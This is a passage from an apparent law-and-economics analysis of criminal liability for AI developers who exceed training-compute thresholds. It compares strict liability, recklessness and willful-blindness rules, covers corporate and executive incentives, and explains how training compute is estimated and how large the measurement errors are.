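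If the net harm is $300 million, the comparison reverses, because the forecast is worth $69 million to society, more than the laboratory would pay. Parker's objection therefore depends on fines being high relative to the harm, and they may not be for a technology whose critics fear a catastrophe.

A legislature worried about wasteful measurement could also lower the fine. At $400 million, the expected penalty falls to about $46 million, and the laboratory goes ahead without measuring. But the same fine must deter a company that stands to gain $2 billion from a deliberate violation, and $400 million is far too little to do that. A mental-state requirement allows a heavy fine for deliberate violations without pushing a laboratory near the threshold into wasteful measurement.

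Lerner and Yahya (2007) report in *"Left Behind" After Sarbanes-Oxley* that Parker also thought a mental-state requirement helps prosecutors with limited information tell careful people from careless ones. Careful people can then show that they took reasonable precautions and need not take excessive ones. Lerner and Yahya go further and predict that harsh penalties with weak mental-state requirements will drive law-abiding executives out of public companies, leaving behind some who are willing to risk getting caught.

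A knowledge rule would do a poor job of separating careless AI laboratories from careful ones, because it protects a laboratory that never built a counter as fully as one that built a good counter and was unlucky. A recklessness rule does better if the careless laboratory was aware of the risk.

### A model of recklessness

*An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness* (Parameswaran, 2021), an unfinished draft, combines Parker's and Hamdani's effects in one model. In the model, someone who does not know whether an act is harmful must decide whether to do it. For AI training, the act is a training run, and it counts as harmful if it exceeds the threshold.

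The developer believes there is a chance p that the run will be over the threshold and a chance φ that the state will detect and punish an overrun. (In Becker's formula, p was the chance of conviction.) Training is worth B to the developer, and the penalty is F. The mental-state requirement is a number π between 0 and 1. The developer is guilty only if the run was over the threshold and the developer had believed the chance of this was at least π. Under strict liability π is 0, and under a knowledge rule it is close to 1.

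If p is below π, the developer has nothing to fear and trains. Otherwise it compares B with the expected penalty, pφF, and trains only if

p < B / (φF).

With B at $50 million, F at $500 million and φ at 50 per cent, the right-hand side is 20 per cent, so under strict liability the laboratory with a 23 per cent risk cancels and the one with a 1.3 per cent risk goes ahead.

Parameswaran then works out which runs would benefit society. Let S be society's net gain from a run that stays below the threshold, and L its net loss from one that does not. On average a run is beneficial if (1 − p)S is greater than pL, or

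p < S / (S + L).

If S is $100 million and L is $300 million, the break-even risk is 25 per cent. Society would want the run with a 23 per cent risk to go ahead, but strict liability stops it. Parameswaran equates recklessness with taking a risk above the break-even level, based on the Model Penal Code's reference to an "unjustifiable" risk. He acknowledges that lawyers disagree about how large a risk has to be to count as reckless.

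A fine of $400 million would solve the problem under strict liability if every developer expected a 50 per cent chance of punishment, because B / (φF) would then also be 25 per cent. But developers are likely to disagree about their chances of being punished. The table shows the highest risk of an overrun that each would accept, with π set at 25 per cent for the recklessness rule.

| Chance of punishment the developer expects | Strict liability, $500 million fine | Strict liability, $2 billion fine | Recklessness, $500 million fine | Recklessness, $2 billion fine |
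|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 25% | 6.3% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 25% | 25% |

Under strict liability, a $500 million fine is too weak for the developer that expects to escape punishment and too strong for the two that fear it most. Raising the fine to $2 billion stops the first developer from taking 50 per cent risks but makes all four give up training runs that society wants. Under the recklessness rule, a developer whose risk is below 25 per cent is not liable, whatever the fine, so the legislature can raise the fine until even the most optimistic developer keeps its risk to 25 per cent.

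Parameswaran proves that the best policy in this basic version of the model is to require proof of recklessness and set the highest permissible fine. This version assumes that punishment in itself neither raises nor lowers social welfare. The result reverses the reasoning of Parker, who took severe penalties as given and saw the mental-state requirement as relief from them. In Parameswaran's model, the requirement makes severe penalties safe to use.

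The result depends on developers having different beliefs about detection, as they probably would for a new offence. If they all had the same beliefs, strict liability with the right fine would work just as well.

It is harder to accept that courts know exactly what the developer believed. A laboratory could write down a forecast of 15 per cent risk while its engineers privately expected 40 per cent. Parameswaran says that recklessness remains the best rule when courts misread beliefs, but the draft leaves that analysis blank. For developers that misjudge how much awareness the law requires, he finds that the best requirement stays close to recklessness, but the highest possible fine is usually a mistake because it deters developers that wrongly think they risk conviction.

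The model also assumes that the fact that makes an act criminal also makes it harmful, but a training run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations is hardly more dangerous than one of 0.98 × 10^26. If a small overrun does society little harm, the break-even risk is close to 100 per cent, and almost no risk of a small overrun is reckless in Parameswaran's sense. The large losses come from runs far over the threshold, and the developers of those runs have little doubt that they are over it. Supporters of licensing could answer that the harm comes from avoiding the agency's review, which is required at or above the threshold. That would justify a larger L, but nobody has a good way to estimate it in dollars.

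If punishment is itself costly, the best π is above the break-even risk, because it is not worth paying to imprison someone whose conduct was only just unjustifiable. If punishment is itself beneficial, for example because fines replace taxes that distort the economy, the best π is lower and may be zero. Parameswaran offers this to explain why strict liability usually comes with fines rather than prison.

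These adjustments may be small for AI training. Suppose half of the developers at the margin would train despite the penalty and the state punishes half of all overruns. If a prison sentence costs society $10 million in total, the best π rises only from 25 to 25.3 per cent. If a $500 million fine saves society $100 million in tax distortions, the best intermediate value of π falls to about 22 per cent, low enough to make the laboratory with the 23 per cent risk guilty. The revenue argument also depends on a steady supply of offenders who pay, although the law is meant to prevent dangerous training.

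### When developers can buy information

So far the developer's risk has been fixed. Parameswaran next lets it consult a source of information that is right with probability γ. Suppose a forecasting tool is right nine times out of ten about whether a run will exceed the threshold. For the laboratory that starts with a 23 per cent risk, Bayes' rule gives a risk after a reassuring forecast of

(0.23 × 0.1) / (0.23 × 0.1 + 0.77 × 0.9) = 3.2 per cent.

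After a worrying forecast the risk is 73 per cent, well above the break-even risk of 25 per cent, so the laboratory should cancel. After a reassuring forecast the risk is below break-even, so it should train. If the forecasting tool is free, using it raises society's expected gain from $8 million to about $62 million. Using a free tool also raises the expected gain, by varying amounts, for any laboratory whose initial risk is between about 3.6 and 75 per cent, because the forecast could change the right decision.

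Under a recklessness rule with π at 25 per cent, however, the laboratory at 23 per cent will not use the tool, because it is already immune and a worrying forecast would remove that immunity. This is Hamdani's problem, and it affects every laboratory between 3.6 and 25 per cent.

Laboratories between 25 and 75 per cent will use the tool because a reassuring forecast would give them immunity. Some of them want only the immunity. A developer that thinks it will never be caught trains whatever the forecast shows, but still buys a forecast in the hope of gaining a defence. Parameswaran notes that this spending is wasted and that heavier penalties reduce it.

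A legislature can get more laboratories to measure by lowering π, but this also punishes some whose risk was justified. With these numbers, the best π is between 3.6 and 25 per cent. It falls as the tool becomes more accurate. If the tool is perfect and free, nobody has a good excuse for not knowing the risk, and the best π is zero, which is strict liability.

Parameswaran shows that paying for information is roughly equivalent to getting less accurate information for free. With S at $100 million and L at $300 million, a perfect tool that costs $30 million is about as useful as a free one that is right 80 per cent of the time. The case for strict liability therefore depends heavily on the engineering question of how accurately and cheaply developers can measure compute.

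Even with good tools, strict liability does not lead every developer to measure the right amount. Developers that expect to be caught measure even when the risk is too small to justify it. Those that put the chance of punishment below 10 per cent do not measure at all, because even if they were sure to overrun, the expected fine would be less than the $50 million they gain. Parameswaran therefore rejects what he takes to be Hamdani's stronger claim, that strict liability leads people to acquire the right amount of information. In his model, that claim is true only if all developers hold the same belief about detection and the fine is set to match that belief.

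### Punishing deliberate ignorance

Lowering π for everyone is a crude way to encourage measurement, because it also subjects laboratories that did measure to a stricter rule. Parameswaran's alternative applies it only to laboratories that chose not to measure. In the example, a laboratory that used the tool would be guilty if it went ahead at a risk of 25 per cent or more, and one that did not would be guilty at 3.6 per cent or more.

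A court would reach the same result by assuming that a laboratory that did not measure had received bad news. It would then treat the risk of the laboratory at 23 per cent as 73 per cent, and find that laboratory reckless. Bad news would raise the other laboratory's risk from 1.3 per cent to only about 11 per cent, so that laboratory had no need to measure and is not guilty.

The laboratory at 23 per cent now has a good reason to measure. The tool is worth about $36 million to it, compared with $30 million under strict liability, because a reassuring forecast gives complete protection under this rule, while under strict liability the laboratory still pays if the forecast is wrong. Parameswaran proves that, with a sufficiently high fine, the rule leads almost all developers both to measure and to train when society would want them to.

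Parameswaran presents this as strong support for the existing doctrine of willful blindness, but his version is much broader than the one American courts use. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A laboratory that puts the chance of an overrun at 23 per cent would probably not meet that test, let alone one that puts it at 4 per cent. A legislature that wanted Parameswaran's rule would have to write it into the statute.

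It would also be difficult to apply, because a court would need to decide what measuring tools were available, how accurate they were, and what risk the laboratory would have seen after a bad result. A simpler version would name an approved method of measuring compute, give a defence to laboratories that followed it and acted on the result, and hold all others strictly liable for overruns. Laboratories at 1.3 per cent would then have to measure or accept a small expected fine, so the rule would cause some of the waste Parker feared. Hamdani, too, ended by seeking alternatives that would encourage people to inform themselves without the harshness of strict liability.

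The same reasoning applies to willfulness, which depends on whether the developer knew the law. Parameswaran suggests that courts refuse to excuse ignorance of the law because a clear law is easy to look up, so legal advice is cheap and nearly always accurate. Advice would be less reliable if the statute didn't say whether repeated stretches of training count towards the total, because two competent lawyers might disagree. A developer that had asked one of them would then have a much better claim to be excused.

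### Fault and reputation

A conviction also affects what other people think of the offender. Deffains and Fluet (2015), in *Social Norms and Legal Design*, asked how this should influence the choice between strict liability and fault for regulatory offences. Their model defines fault as doing harm when the gain was too small to justify it. It assumes people know all the relevant facts, so it does not deal with measurement directly. It is useful here because it includes a court's cost of investigating the circumstances, which any mental-state requirement also imposes.

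When reputations play no role, strict liability is the better rule for fines. People commit the offence if their gain is greater than the expected fine, so the two rules deter equally well, but strict liability saves the cost of establishing fault. If establishing fault costs nothing, the rules are equivalent. For prison, Deffains and Fluet, like Polinsky and Shavell, find a fault rule preferable, as long as establishing fault costs less than the sentence would cost society.

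They then add a group of public-spirited people who avoid unjustified harm anyway, and assume that everyone wants to be taken for one of them. A conviction under a fault rule suggests bad character, but one under strict liability is weaker evidence of it because public-spirited people sometimes commit the act for good reasons and are convicted too. Suppose the fine is $60 million, the chance of conviction is 50 per cent, and a conviction costs a company $40 million in lost customers and staff under a fault rule but only $10 million under strict liability. The expected penalty is then $50 million under the fault rule and $35 million under strict liability.

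Strict liability can still deter more if offending is so common that a clean record makes a person stand out. In the model, this happens only if public-spirited people are a minority and the state detects more than half of harmful acts. If a fifth of people are public-spirited and the act is unjustified in 80 per cent of cases, the state must detect more than 68 per cent of harmful acts. If at least half of people are public-spirited, fault is the better rule, provided that establishing fault is not too expensive.

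All of this depends on people agreeing that the conduct is wrong. Deffains and Fluet conclude that when people would hardly disapprove of an act if it were legal, strict liability works as well as fault and is cheaper. Exceeding a compute threshold by 2 per cent is probably such an offence, since few customers would leave a company over it. People would disapprove much more of a company that secretly trained a model an agency had judged too dangerous. Their analysis therefore fits a law that fines overruns without proof of fault and reserves criminal convictions for developers that knew what they were doing.

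Most of the results reverse for people who enjoy a bad reputation because their friends are offenders too. For them, strict liability tends to work better because a conviction reveals less about the offender. The same would apply to an AI company whose investors and engineers admired it for defying the regulator, and a conviction for knowingly breaking the law might even help it recruit.

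## Risk aversion and incentives inside the firm

Even if a company's investors would approve of it breaking the law, it still needs a manager who is willing to do so. Becker's condition treats the offender as one person, but in a company the shareholders pay the fine, an executive may go to prison, and the engineers who let a training run exceed the threshold may lose no more than a bonus.

### A 1 per cent chance of prison

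People are risk-averse if they would rather lose a fixed sum than take a gamble with the same average loss. Suppose an executive's savings and future earnings are worth $10 million, and a conviction, with the prison term and the end of her career, would be as bad for her as losing $9 million. A 1 per cent chance of conviction then costs her $90,000 on average. If her well-being rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so that every halving hurts equally, the most she would pay to remove the risk is x, in millions of dollars, where

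log(10 − x) = 0.99 × log 10 + 0.01 × log 1.

An executive whose well-being follows the logarithm of wealth would pay about $228,000, two and a half times the average loss. A more cautious executive, whose well-being follows −1/wealth, would pay about $826,000, or nine times the average loss.

Shareholders have much less to fear. A $4 billion fine takes about 4 per cent off the value of a company worth $100 billion. An investor who keeps 0.5 per cent of a $1 million portfolio in that company loses $200. If the chance of the fine is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $2, and the investor has no reason to pay much more than that to avoid the risk.

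Suppose a laboratory could remove a 1 per cent chance of conviction by ending a training run slightly early and forgoing $20 million in profit. If the fine is $500 million, the expected fine is $5 million, so shareholders gain $15 million on average by continuing. An executive who receives 0.1 per cent of profits gains only $15,000 on average and would stop the run.

Real executives may be less cautious than this. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites evidence that a likely small penalty deters people more than an unlikely large one with the same expected value. If that is true of executives, a 1 per cent chance of prison could deter them less than its expected value implies.

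It also matters who makes the decision, and at a large laboratory probably no one person makes all of it. The chief executive and the board would have to approve the budget for a run at ten times the threshold, and would know whether the company had a licence. An overrun from 0.9 to 1.02 × 10^26 is more likely to come from engineers who add data and repeat failed stretches of training. These engineers may care a good deal about the model's test scores but hardly at all about the company's fines.

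### Paying managers to take the risk

The executive's caution costs shareholders $15 million on average, and they could persuade her to take the risk for much less. An extra $215,000 or so would be enough for the first executive, and about $570,000 for the more cautious one. Shareholders can't openly reward a crime in a contract, but they can offer a larger share of profits.

In *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) modelled how shareholders adjust a manager's pay when the company faces a fine. The manager divides effort between a useful activity and a profitable but harmful one. In their numerical example, the harm is 9 units without a fine. A modest fine on the company reduces it to 7.65 if the manager's contract stays the same. But the fine also reduces the manager's reward for working hard, so shareholders raise the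 manager's share of profits from 0.40 to 0.42 per cent. The harm then rises to 8.17, undoing nearly 40 per cent of the fine's effect.

Fining the manager personally works better if the fine is large enough. Otherwise, the company can offset it by raising the manager's stake again, or by insuring or indemnifying the manager. Prison is harder to offset because nobody else can serve the sentence, but the company can still pay the manager in advance for taking the risk, as with the bonus in the earlier example.

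Suppose, in the same model, that the company pays a fixed fine whenever the harmful activity exceeds a limit. With no limit, it would choose a level of 0.36. As the state lowers the limit from 0.36 to about 0.10, the company obeys and the harm falls by almost half. If the limit is lower still, obeying costs more than the fine, so the company returns to 0.36 and pays. Similarly, a legislature that lowered its compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP without raising a small fixed fine might lose the compliance it already had.

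Admati and colleagues assume throughout that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable. Their results therefore apply to a fine of $1 million a day on a $2 billion training run, but not to a fine that exceeds the gain divided by the chance of conviction.

The evidence on pay is mixed, and all of it consists of correlations from other industries. Arlen and Kraakman cite several studies, including work by the economist Mark Cohen and the criminologist Sally Simpson, which suggest that certain corporate crimes are more common where pay or performance reviews depend on short-run profits. They also cite a finding that public companies are more likely to offend when their managers own less of the company. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger stake encourages crime, unless a stake makes managers think further ahead than an annual bonus does.

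### Punishing employees as well as the firm

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give a reason for the state to punish employees even when fines already give their company the right incentive. The company can penalize its employees only so much. It can dismiss them, but they may find other jobs, and it can sue them only for what they own.

In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 4 per cent if the employee is careless and 1 per cent if the employee takes care, which costs the employee $2,000. Care reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so it is worthwhile. The company is strictly liable and wants the employee to take care, but the worst it can do after an accident is withhold wages of about $32,000. Taking care therefore saves the employee only about $970 in expected wages, which is less than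 the $2,000 it costs, so the employee doesn't do it.

Now suppose the state adds a $100,000 fine on the employee. Taking care is then worth about $4,000 to the employee, who therefore takes care. The company must raise wages to cover the risk of the fine and the cost of care, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents. Polinsky and Shavell would also reduce the company's liability by the $100,000 that the employee pays. Otherwise the company and the employee together would pay more than the harm, and the company's product would become too expensive.

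An AI laboratory may have more power over its staff than this company does. If an engineer holds $3 million of shares that the laboratory can cancel, the laboratory can threaten a heavy loss without the state's help. The threat is weaker if the engineer has just joined or if a competitor would make up the loss.

The choice of mental state should depend on whether the defendant is the company or an employee. Polinsky and Shavell recommend strict liability for the company, so that its prices reflect all the harm it causes, and negligence for employees. An employee who meets the standard of care escapes punishment completely, which is a strong reason to meet it. Court errors weaken the case for negligence, because an employee who fears being wrongly found negligent may take too much care or avoid useful work, especially if the employee is risk-averse.

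American law doesn't always excuse employees who were careful. Levenson (1993), in *Good Faith Defenses*, cites a Pennsylvania truck driver convicted in 1948 of driving an overloaded truck, although a state-licensed weighmaster had given him a certificate with the wrong weight. An engineer who relied on a faulty compute counter would be in the same position. Levenson proposes a defence for people who took active steps to obey the law and made an honest and reasonable mistake of fact. The accused would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, an unusually heavy burden. The defence would apply only to offences that carry prison, and strict liability would remain for those punishable only by fines.

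### Logs that can convict the laboratory

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that strict liability can discourage a company from monitoring its employees, even though it is meant to encourage this. Monitoring prevents some offences, but it also produces evidence of the rest, for which the company is liable.

Arlen and Kraakman illustrate the argument with numbers that fit compute logs well. Suppose that without logs, five teams at a laboratory exceed the threshold in a year, and the state detects one overrun in five. If the fine is F for each detected overrun, the laboratory expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F. With logs, the teams take more care and only three exceed the threshold. But prosecutors can subpoena the logs, so the chance of detection rises to one half, and the laboratory expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of logging.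 Logging therefore loses the laboratory money whatever the fine, and a larger fine increases the loss.

The result would change if the logs prevented at least four of the five overruns. A counter that stopped a run just below the threshold might do that, but a log that auditors read at year's end probably would not. The problem also disappears if the cloud provider's bills would prove the total anyway. Arlen's argument is therefore strongest against relying on strict liability to make laboratories that own their hardware keep good records for later review.

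It does not support a knowledge rule. Under that rule, the same logs would be even more dangerous to keep, because they could also help prove what the staff knew.

The laboratory's promise to check the logs may also lack credibility. Once the teams believe the logs are being checked, only three go over, whether or not anyone checks. The laboratory then expects to pay 0.6F if it secretly does nothing and 1.5F plus costs if it keeps its promise. Employees can work this out and may ignore the announcement.

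One solution is to excuse companies that monitor well. The laboratory would keep logs to escape liability, but it would then have no reason to consider the harm from the remaining overruns when deciding how many runs to plan near the threshold. Another is to bar prosecutors from using a company's own logs against it, but Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust the authorities to ignore what they learned from the logs.

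A third is to adjust the fine. If a laboratory with logs pays 0.4F instead of F, its expected fine for each overrun is 0.2F with or without logs, and logging reduces the expected yearly total from F to 0.6F. Arlen and Kraakman think the most widely useful version combines a high fine for companies that fail to monitor, investigate or report with a lower fine for those that do, equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. If each overrun causes $20 million of harm, a laboratory with good logs would pay $40 million for each one detected. With three overruns and $10 million spent on logging, its expected yearly cost is $70 million. The fine for a laboratory without logs would have to exceed $70 million to make logging worthwhile, and about $117 million to make the laboratory keep its promise once the staff believed it.

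American enforcement already has some of these features. Arlen (2022) describes a federal policy that combines broad corporate liability with rewards for companies that report themselves and cooperate fully. Admati and colleagues object that such rewards can increase total harm, because they make offending more profitable until it is discovered. To show how far leniency has gone, they quote a May 2025 Justice Department announcement that companies which report themselves, cooperate fully and remedy the misconduct will not face charges.

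Each argument can be correct for a different kind of overrun. The $40 million fine is appropriate for a laboratory whose engineers lost count, but a deliberate violator with $2 billion to gain would keep perfect logs and pay it. A legislature could limit the discount to overruns that no manager knew about or intended. The size of the fine would then depend on what managers knew, even though the offence would not require proof of knowledge.

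Very severe corporate penalties may make the problem worse. Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of destroying a firm, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, can discourage monitoring within professional firms. The "corporate death penalty" in Sanders and Casar's plan is such a threat, and might make a laboratory hesitate to create records that could trigger it.

Even so, a laboratory can't train a large model without keeping records. Jennings concludes in *Criminal Recordkeeping* that people who run illegal businesses create records because their work is complicated and keep them because it lasts a long time. In one example, a chief financial officer used a spreadsheet to manage an accounting fraud. A training run that lasts months on thousands of chips is at least as complicated, and the engineers need records to know which stretches failed and where to restart.

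They don't need the legal total, though, and may not need the raw logs once the model is finished. A laboratory could delete the logs after a month and call it routine housekeeping. Jennings recommends policies that encourage businesses to retain records. For compute, the law would have to specify which quantities a developer must log and how long it must keep the records.

### Executives convicted without proof of knowledge

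For decades, American food and drug law has held managers to something close to strict criminal liability. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld convictions of company heads because of their responsibility for the business. Park, who ran a supermarket chain with rats in one of its warehouses, was fined $250. Under this "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, as Skadden (2018) summarises it, an officer is guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so, unless doing so was "objectively impossible".

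Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the misdemeanor requires no intent, while the felony requires intent to defraud or mislead, according to Subject to Inquiry's *Executive Order on Overcriminalization Food Drug and Cosmetic Act* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011) reports that the misdemeanor carries at most a year in prison and that defendants had typically received only probation.

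Prosecutors seldom use the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022), in *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, searched court records, press releases and the legal literature for cases against drug and device executives since 2000. They found 13, involving executives at six companies. All 13 ended in conviction, 11 of them through guilty pleas. In 10 of the cases, prosecutors alleged that the executive was personally involved or complicit, although the doctrine doesn't require it. Most of the large settlements with companies in the same period led to no liability for any executive.

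The best-known exception is Purdue, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. Its parent company paid about $600 million, and three executives pleaded guilty without any allegation that they knew of the offence. They received probation, community service and fines, according to Mondaq's *Introduction* to the doctrine. The most serious consequence was a 12-year exclusion from federal health programmes, which may be worse than a few months in prison for someone who works in the drug industry. In 2012 an appeals court ordered the government to reconsider the length of the exclusion.

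Some later sentences have included prison. Mondaq's *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea* reports six months for the chief executive of the drug maker Indivior and three months each for two executives of an egg company after a salmonella outbreak. It calls such charges a potent deterrent. That is a lawyer's judgement, and with so few cases it would be hard to detect any effect on executives' behaviour, their pay or who is willing to take the job.

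Recent cases provide even less evidence about strict liability. In March 2025 three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics, whose devices gave falsely low readings for lead in blood, pleaded guilty to felonies, and the government accused them of concealing the fault. Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow*, nevertheless presents this as a use of the *Park* doctrine. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) notes that several other device companies settled criminal investigations in 2025 without pleading guilty.

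Outside food and drug law, senior executives are also the least likely to face charges. Coffee (2022) thinks the threat of punishment deters executives, but senior ones are much harder to identify and prosecute. *Jobs and Punishment* reports that only about a third of the deals in which public companies avoided or postponed prosecution led to charges against individuals, mostly middle- and low-ranking employees. If an AI law followed this pattern, the engineer who restarted the training run would be more likely to face charges than the executive who set its budget.

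### A large laboratory, a start-up and a university

The same strict-liability law could affect three developers differently. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of conviction, which it could remove by ending its training run early. A conviction could bring a fine of up to $500 million and prison for the person in charge. Each person in charge has the same wealth and dislike of risk as the first executive, so each would need to gain about $215,000 to accept the risk. One developer is a start-up that has only $50 million, and its founder, who is in charge, owns 30 per cent of the company. Another is a university, where the professor in charge values the longer run at $50,000, mostly for its effect on future grants.

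| | Large laboratory | Start-up | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit lost by ending the run early | $20 million | $2 million | None |
| Expected fine | $5 million | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| What the organisation prefers | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| Personal gain from continuing | $15,000 | $450,000 | $50,000 |
| What the person in charge prefers | Stop | Continue | Stop |

These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact amounts. Strict liability discourages the university most because the professor bears a personal risk and gets no share of any profit. At the large laboratory, the outcome depends on whether shareholders raise the executive's pay. The founder continues because she keeps much of the profit and the company can't pay most of the fine.

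Many convicted companies have resembled the start-up. Arlen and Kraakman cite figures showing that more than 95 per cent of the firms convicted in American federal courts from 1984 to 1988 had only a few owners, and that about 36 per cent of organisations convicted from 1984 to 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they did. Small companies may be so common among those convicted partly because they are easier to convict. Arlen and Kraakman add that the threat of dismissal does little to deter people who will lose their jobs anyway unless they offend. A founder whose company will fail without a better model is in a similar position.

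A knowledge rule would let all three continue. If the law instead kept strict liability for organisations but imprisoned only people who had measured carelessly, a careful professor would no longer fear prison. The university might still stop the run, because it would face the same expected fine of $5 million and earn nothing from continuing.

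## How accurately developers can measure training compute

A law that excuses developers who measured carefully works only if careful measurement is possible, and the argument for strict liability also requires it to be cheap. It seems to be both for most training runs. Engineers can usually count a run's operations to within a few per cent, but they may not know which operations the law includes.

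### Two ways of counting

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction, then works backward to find how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, so

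training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

This works for a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters go into the formula.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts it at 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

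The laboratory that planned a run of 0.9 × 10^26 operations could reach that total by training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. It can check this figure against its hardware. If it ran 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, for 26 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform 0.89 × 10^26 operations, which is nearly the same total.

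If the engineers entered a utilisation of 46 per cent instead of 40, the hardware method would give 1.02 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, while the formula would still give 0.9 × 10^26. Both can't be right, because the number of tokens fixes the amount of work, and chips running at 46 per cent would have finished it three or four days early. A gap like this means either an input is wrong or the chips did work the formula leaves out.

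Engineers who estimate training compute from a chip's peak speed can also use the peak for the wrong number format. The same chip performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an engineer who uses the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run will report about half the true total.

Developers can measure utilisation without changing their training software. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) derives it from the chip's clock speed and a built-in counter of how busy its matrix-multiplication units are. But such a counter records everything the chip does, including work that a statute might exclude.

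### How large the errors are

For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, according to Erben and colleagues. Most of the gap comes from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, which takes more computation for long texts. A similar correction would raise the laboratory's figure from 0.9 × 10^26 to 0.96 × 10^26, still under the threshold. The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. The simple formula's error for Llama is slightly above that limit.

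The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models include a test for when developers can ignore the compute used by attention, but the test appears to contain a drafting mistake. It compares the model's number of parameters with a twelfth of the length of the text in tokens. Any modern language model would pass, since it has billions of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whom the Commission cites for the formula, used the width of the model's layers instead of the number of parameters. That width is usually in the thousands, while a twelfth of a 131,000-token text is about 11,000, so many models would fail the test if it used width.

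Published comparisons of the two methods show larger gaps. Across 23 models whose developers disclosed enough detail, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of 1.4 times, with a standard deviation of 0.68. These are outsiders' reconstructions from public figures, so they are probably better evidence of how well a regulator could check a developer's total from a distance than of how well the developer knows it. An error that large in developers' own totals would be alarming, since a laboratory at 0.9 × 10^26 by one method could be at 1.26 × 10^26 by the other.

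One of the Commission's examples shows how inaccurate such a reconstruction can be. An unnamed model with one billion parameters took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 operations. For the formula to give the same figure, the model would have to have been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest number in any other example. Even at 20 per cent utilisation, it would have needed 44 trillion. The chips were probably doing something else as well, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate.

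Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator average them. The main text recommends the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean. If the two estimates were 0.85 × 10^26 and 1.19 × 10^26, the geometric mean would be 1.006 × 10^26 and the harmonic mean 0.992 × 10^26, so whether the developer had committed an offence would depend on which average the regulator used. They also suggest that developers need not track minor operations in detail if these come to less than 20 per cent of the total. This is reasonable for the thresholds they have in mind, which sort models by factors of ten, but it would be strange for a crime that begins at an exact number.

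The Commission is more tolerant still, accepting any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 per cent, provided the developer documents its assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin applies to the estimate and does not raise the threshold. If the limit were 10^26, an acceptable estimate could be 0.9 × 10^26 when the true total was 1.17 × 10^26. To be sure of complying despite errors that large, a developer would have to plan for no more than 0.77 × 10^26, giving up almost a quarter of the permitted compute.

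The Commission set the margin partly for estimates that developers make before training ends. Developers have already chosen the two numbers in the formula when they make these estimates. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the main training begins whether a model will cross a threshold. They infer this from limited public information and from the planning that such expensive projects require. The forecast matters less once the run starts, because a laboratory can program its system to stop before the model reaches a threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters, for example, reaches 10^26 operations at about 33.3 trillion tokens.

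Hardware failures add little to training compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced utilisation by about 1 per cent. Repeating stretches of training after failures would therefore explain only a small part of an overrun from 0.9 to 1.02 × 10^26. Most of it would have to come from extra data, which somebody has to decide to add.

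### Training without a fixed number of tokens

Compute is harder to forecast for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Developers don't know in advance how long the model's answers will be. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares several methods that all need two forward passes and one backward pass per update, but their total compute still depends strongly on the length of the answers. One method took less time per step than ordinary reinforcement learning, despite using a larger second model, because its answers became shorter.

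In 2025, Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that reinforcement learning for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the laboratory planned 0.75 × 10^26 operations for pre-training and 0.15 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, and the model's answers during reinforcement learning were two-thirds longer than expected, the total would reach the 10^26 threshold. The engineers would see this happening, but their forecast would have been wrong by much more than a few per cent. Epoch AI also reported that compute for reinforcement learning had been growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

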